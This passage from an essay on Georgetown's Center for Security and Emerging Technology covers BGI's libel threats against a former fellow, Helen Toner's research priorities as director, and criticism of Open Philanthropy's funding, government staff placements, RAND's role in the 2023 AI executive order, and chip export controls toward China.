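BGI Group is a Chinese genomics company that some American security analysts distrust. At the 2022 Senate hearing, another witness, James Mulvenon, named BGI when describing concerns about research ethics and links to the Chinese military. Anna Puglisi, then a senior fellow at CSET, had testified before the same committee in August 2021 on Chinese counterintelligence threats. She later wrote a CSET report, and BGI threatened her with a libel claim over it.

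Puglisi had left CSET by September 2024, when she described the threats to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Georgetown had at first refused to indemnify her, meaning it would not promise to cover her legal costs. After she testified, a university representative said Georgetown stood "fully behind the report" and was prepared to defend it and its authors if the letters led to formal legal action.

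Georgetown's public support was clear, but it came only after Puglisi had complained to Congress. A firm promise to defend researchers matters more at a center that takes no institutional positions, because responsibility for the conclusions falls on the researchers. If they doubt that the university will defend them, they may avoid writing about companies that can afford to sue.

### Toner's priorities since September 2025

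Toner kept the emphasis on China. She wrote in the annual report that CSET had reviewed its strategy after the change of director and would be "doubling down" on the American and Chinese technology industries. CSET would also continue studying how the United States can use AI responsibly in national security work.

CSET's most prominent report of 2025 came out in September, the month she took over, so it was largely produced under Murdick. Its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to learn who supplies the Chinese military. They found newer vendors alongside the traditional state-owned contractors, and concluded that China's commercial sector was helping the military adopt AI. The Wall Street Journal covered the report in an exclusive, and it informed congressional oversight of chip exports. In October John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, gave the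 keynote at a CSET conference based partly on the report's findings.

Toner expanded the agenda with Project ATLAS, which builds on the Map of Science and uses language models to extract information from scientific papers and spot emerging fields. She also added more work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI systems. She told CSET that researchers once had to choose between concrete questions about basic systems and speculation about advanced ones, but could now often study fairly advanced systems directly.

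CSET's study of automated AI research is the clearest example of this second addition. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on AI systems that help build their successors, which companies had already begun to use. The participants disagreed strongly. In January 2026 CSET published a report on where they unexpectedly agreed, where they truly differed and what data might settle the differences. Toner wrote that people in the AI industry talked about the subject constantly while policymakers hardly discussed it. This is close to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for in 2019. But the workshop probably took place before Toner became director, so Murdick deserves some of the credit.

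Toner has also testified to Congress about frontier AI. In May 2025, while Murdick was still director, she appeared before a House Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing on trade secrets and the AI race with China. According to CSET, she recommended ways to improve security and transparency around advanced American AI. She testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026.

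## Criticisms of CSET's funding, government ties and emphasis on competition

Most public criticism of CSET concerns its main funder, Open Philanthropy, and the government jobs its staff later held. Journalists and a Republican senator have argued that Open Philanthropy gained influence over federal AI policy by paying for the experts whom officials then hired or consulted. Critics also object that treating AI as a national security issue speeds up the competition that makes accidents more likely.

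### Open Philanthropy's influence

The argument about influence is that a foundation can find experts who already agree with it and pay them for long enough to build a reputation. Officials who need expertise then turn to those people, and may mistake the foundation's priorities for the consensus of the field. This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere, follows the rules and takes no orders. Open Philanthropy's own statements fit this account fairly well, since it backed both Matheny and Danzig partly because they already shared its concerns.

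Politico published the best-known version of the charge in October 2023, in the investigation "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". Lazzaro (2023) summarized it for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators whom Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee planning a licensing system for AI. Critics feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies.

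Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and CSET says openly that one of its purposes is to prepare people for government. Individual placements are much harder to trace. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) did not know how often agencies used the law that allows many of these placements.

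Lazzaro does not mention CSET. CSET's clearest link to the fellowships is through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in government and think tanks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs both used to work at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was putting its staff into Congress, where they could end up writing AI laws, and called this a conflict of interest.

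Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen fellows for ideology, and that their host offices decide what they work on. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. These placements are decent evidence against party bias, but they don't address the concern about a funder whose priorities appeal to both parties. Horizon's profiles describe two fellows who worked on export controls, one of whom supported them while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

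Open Philanthropy also funded many groups besides CSET. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. The recipients included the Center for a New American Security and the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist. An official could consult several of these groups and still hear only from people whom one foundation had chosen to support. Matsakis thought lawmakers needed to hear from people outside this circle.

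The complaint about long-term risk applies less to CSET than to some of the other organizations, because CSET's best-known early reports were about competition with China. If Open Philanthropy had used its money to direct CSET's research, the center would probably have published more on accidents and arms races, which worried the foundation most.

### How the government borrows staff from a university

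The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, and certain nonprofits. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* explains the terms. The agency, the employer and the employee sign a written agreement, which OPM does not have to approve. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The employee must have worked for that employer for at least 90 days beforehand, and can return afterward to the same job or a comparable one. Assigned staff may lead projects but may not formally appraise or discipline federal employees.

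The agency and the employer negotiate who pays. The agency can cover all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that whichever organization benefits more should pay more.

Cusick (2006), in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*, set out the ethics rules for borrowed staff while directing the Office of Government Ethics. These staff almost always remain employees of their home institution, but the main federal conflict-of-interest laws still apply to them. Without a waiver, they cannot take official action that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of the institution. But someone on leave from a university may work on general policies that affect it only as one of many institutions. Borrowed staff also cannot represent their home institution before the government during the loan, and some restrictions on representing others continue afterward. Depending on the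 post, they may have to disclose their finances publicly.

Federal employees normally cannot accept a salary from anyone else for government work, but the Act allows home institutions to pay the staff they lend to the government.

These rules cover the finances of the employee and the home institution. Cusick does not mention the investments of the institution's donors. So a borrowed professor can apparently work on a policy that affects a company that a donor to the university has invested in, as long as the university's own finances are not at stake. Much of what critics object to therefore seems to be legal.

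### Ben Buchanan's move to the White House

Ben Buchanan directed CSET's CyberAI Project before he joined the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported, based on records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring Buchanan into the White House and asked him to help write its AI policies. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

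On this evidence, taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's work in government. Private money does seem to have paid for other White House staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described an earlier Politico report that Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at OSTP, where Matheny was a deputy director. Aidinoff later became the office's chief of staff.

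The Examiner also pointed to the investments of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who, with his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Buchanan later helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

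In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had drawn a much stronger conclusion from this kind of connection. He asked four agencies for records of the staff they had hired or borrowed to carry out Biden's AI policy (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, 2024). In his letter to the National Science Foundation, he alleged that large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Examiner was more cautious, writing that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean that its donors had dictated their views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

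Buchanan told the paper that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND for comment from Matheny but printed none.

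In 2020, before Anthropic's first funding round, CSET researchers recommended strict limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. This counts against the idea that the chip policy began as a favor to Anthropic. The technology industry was also divided. Many companies wanted looser rules on selling chips abroad, and the chipmaker Nvidia is itself a CSET donor.

But Moskovitz had a financial interest in a company that supported the controls. According to the Examiner, he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Critics could reasonably answer that he should have done so four years earlier.

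A more plausible concern is that Matheny recruited Buchanan from the center he had founded. He may have known that Buchanan was good, and few people had the right expertise. But the White House then had two people from one small organization working on AI, which made it more likely that they would share assumptions nobody else there would question.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

Critics made similar charges about RAND after Matheny became its president. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required companies building powerful general-purpose models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz alleged that RAND had "an outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly that section.

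Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts. He added that the order included all six policies that Jeff Alstott, who directed a RAND center on technology and security, had recommended to Congress. A RAND spokesperson had described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also raised Matheny's ties to Anthropic, which had announced him in September 2023 as a member of the trust that oversees the company.

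RAND was clearly involved. As the Examiner reported in its article on Horizon, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week. How much RAND contributed is less clear. The order's overlap with Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, because he testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. Officials had probably written much of it by then, and Alstott may have recommended ideas that were already in the draft.

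Cruz also wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, which matches the foundation's records. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million that April, citing its admiration for Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy in October, the month of the order. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion. He put the money into technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a center for studying China, and a fund for research that policymakers could use.

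More money followed, also at Matheny's discretion:

- Open Philanthropy (2024) gave $2.5 million for the training program and the research fund.
- After July 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. This appears to be Alstott's center under a slightly different name.
- In May 2025 it gave a further $2.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

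These gifts total $27 million. None of their stated purposes was to help write the order, though a research fund for policymakers could easily have paid for related work. Matheny told ChinaTalk that RAND had about 2,000 people, so it depended on the foundation far less than CSET did.

Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, because most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. The critics in Politico's first investigation feared that the network would spare technology companies from regulation, while Cruz thought it had imposed too much. Both Cruz and those critics thought established companies would benefit.

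Matheny had left CSET more than two years before the order, so RAND's part in it is weak evidence of CSET's own influence. It does suggest that Open Philanthropy was backing Matheny as much as any institution he led.

### The arms-race objection

Another objection would apply even if CSET's funding were spread evenly across many donors. When analysts describe AI as a contest with China, officials come to see falling behind as the main danger, so they spend more to move faster and try to hold China back. China does the same, and each government becomes less willing to accept delays for safety. If the same analysts then warn about accidents, they are asking officials to slow down in a race they have said the country must win.

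Critics usually make this argument about US policy toward China in general, and it is hard to find one who names CSET. But CSET researchers Arnold and Toner had accepted a central part of it when they warned that competitive pressure makes accidents more likely.

CSET's defenders can reply that officials were already preoccupied with superiority in 2019 and would have ignored a center that refused to discuss it. They can also argue that a country with a comfortable lead has time to test its systems carefully. That argument works only if the country uses the time for testing and its rival doesn't respond by speeding up.

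Both sides can cite CSET's record. Murdick's opening statement to the Senate in 2022 dealt only with competition, but the center also produced detailed work on accidents and on how rivals can avoid misreading each other. The 2023 order, which RAND helped write under CSET's founder, also dealt directly with safety testing, so at least some people from this circle brought concerns other than superiority into government policy.

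### Chip export controls as a test

Export controls on chips are the best test of this objection, because former CSET staff worked on them and CSET had published on the subject. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the controls, according to the Examiner. In *Nvidia has done just fine*, Combs (2025) reported on a talk in which Buchanan defended the Biden administration's policy. He argued that computing power is fundamental to AI, and that the United States and its allies have an extraordinary advantage in it and should therefore be careful about where they send it.

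Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security under Biden, gave a similar explanation in an interview that the law firm Covington (2026) summarized. He said security officials worried less about the chips themselves than about China using them to build AI useful to its military. He also said that a shortage of computing power was one of China's main constraints, and that selling it advanced chips would narrow the American lead.

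Both explanations are about keeping an advantage, but there is also a safety argument for the controls. According to the Examiner, many effective altruists support them partly because they think China has too few safeguards on AI research, and Danzig had a similar worry. However, a government can accept this argument without making its own systems any safer.

David Sacks, as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that the controls had backfired. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, he said overly strict limits had helped Huawei and other Chinese companies close the gap in chip design. He also said that people had thought Chinese AI models were years behind until the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the gap was only months. Although Sacks wanted the United States to win the race, his complaint supports one part of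 the arms-race objection, that a rival under pressure will work harder to catch up.

Khan and Flynn had anticipated some of this when they advised against cutting China off from finished chips, which the 2022 controls partly did. If Sacks is right about Huawei, his evidence counts more against the government's policy than against CSET's published advice. However, one of CSET's former project directors helped design that policy, which is awkward for the center.

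The Trump administration has since loosened some of the rules. In May 2025 it promised to replace Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which limited chip sales to many countries, though Semafor later reported that officials had not decided whether to replace it. By January 2026 the administration had also relaxed the controls on selling advanced chips to China, the change Estevez was criticizing.

CSET's share of the credit or blame for the controls is hard to determine. Its papers came first, but security officials had their own reasons to limit China's military. By October 2023, RAND and several other groups with money from Open Philanthropy were also working on the issue. An official's account of a CSET paper changing a decision, or early drafts of the controls that borrowed from one, would be stronger evidence of its influence.

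Buchanan's work is also ambiguous evidence of the center's influence. If he answered only to the president and his senior staff, as he says, the controls were the administration's policy, and CSET can claim little credit beyond having trained him. If he brought the center's ideas into the White House, CSET had more influence, but the critics' questions about who funded those ideas are harder to dismiss.
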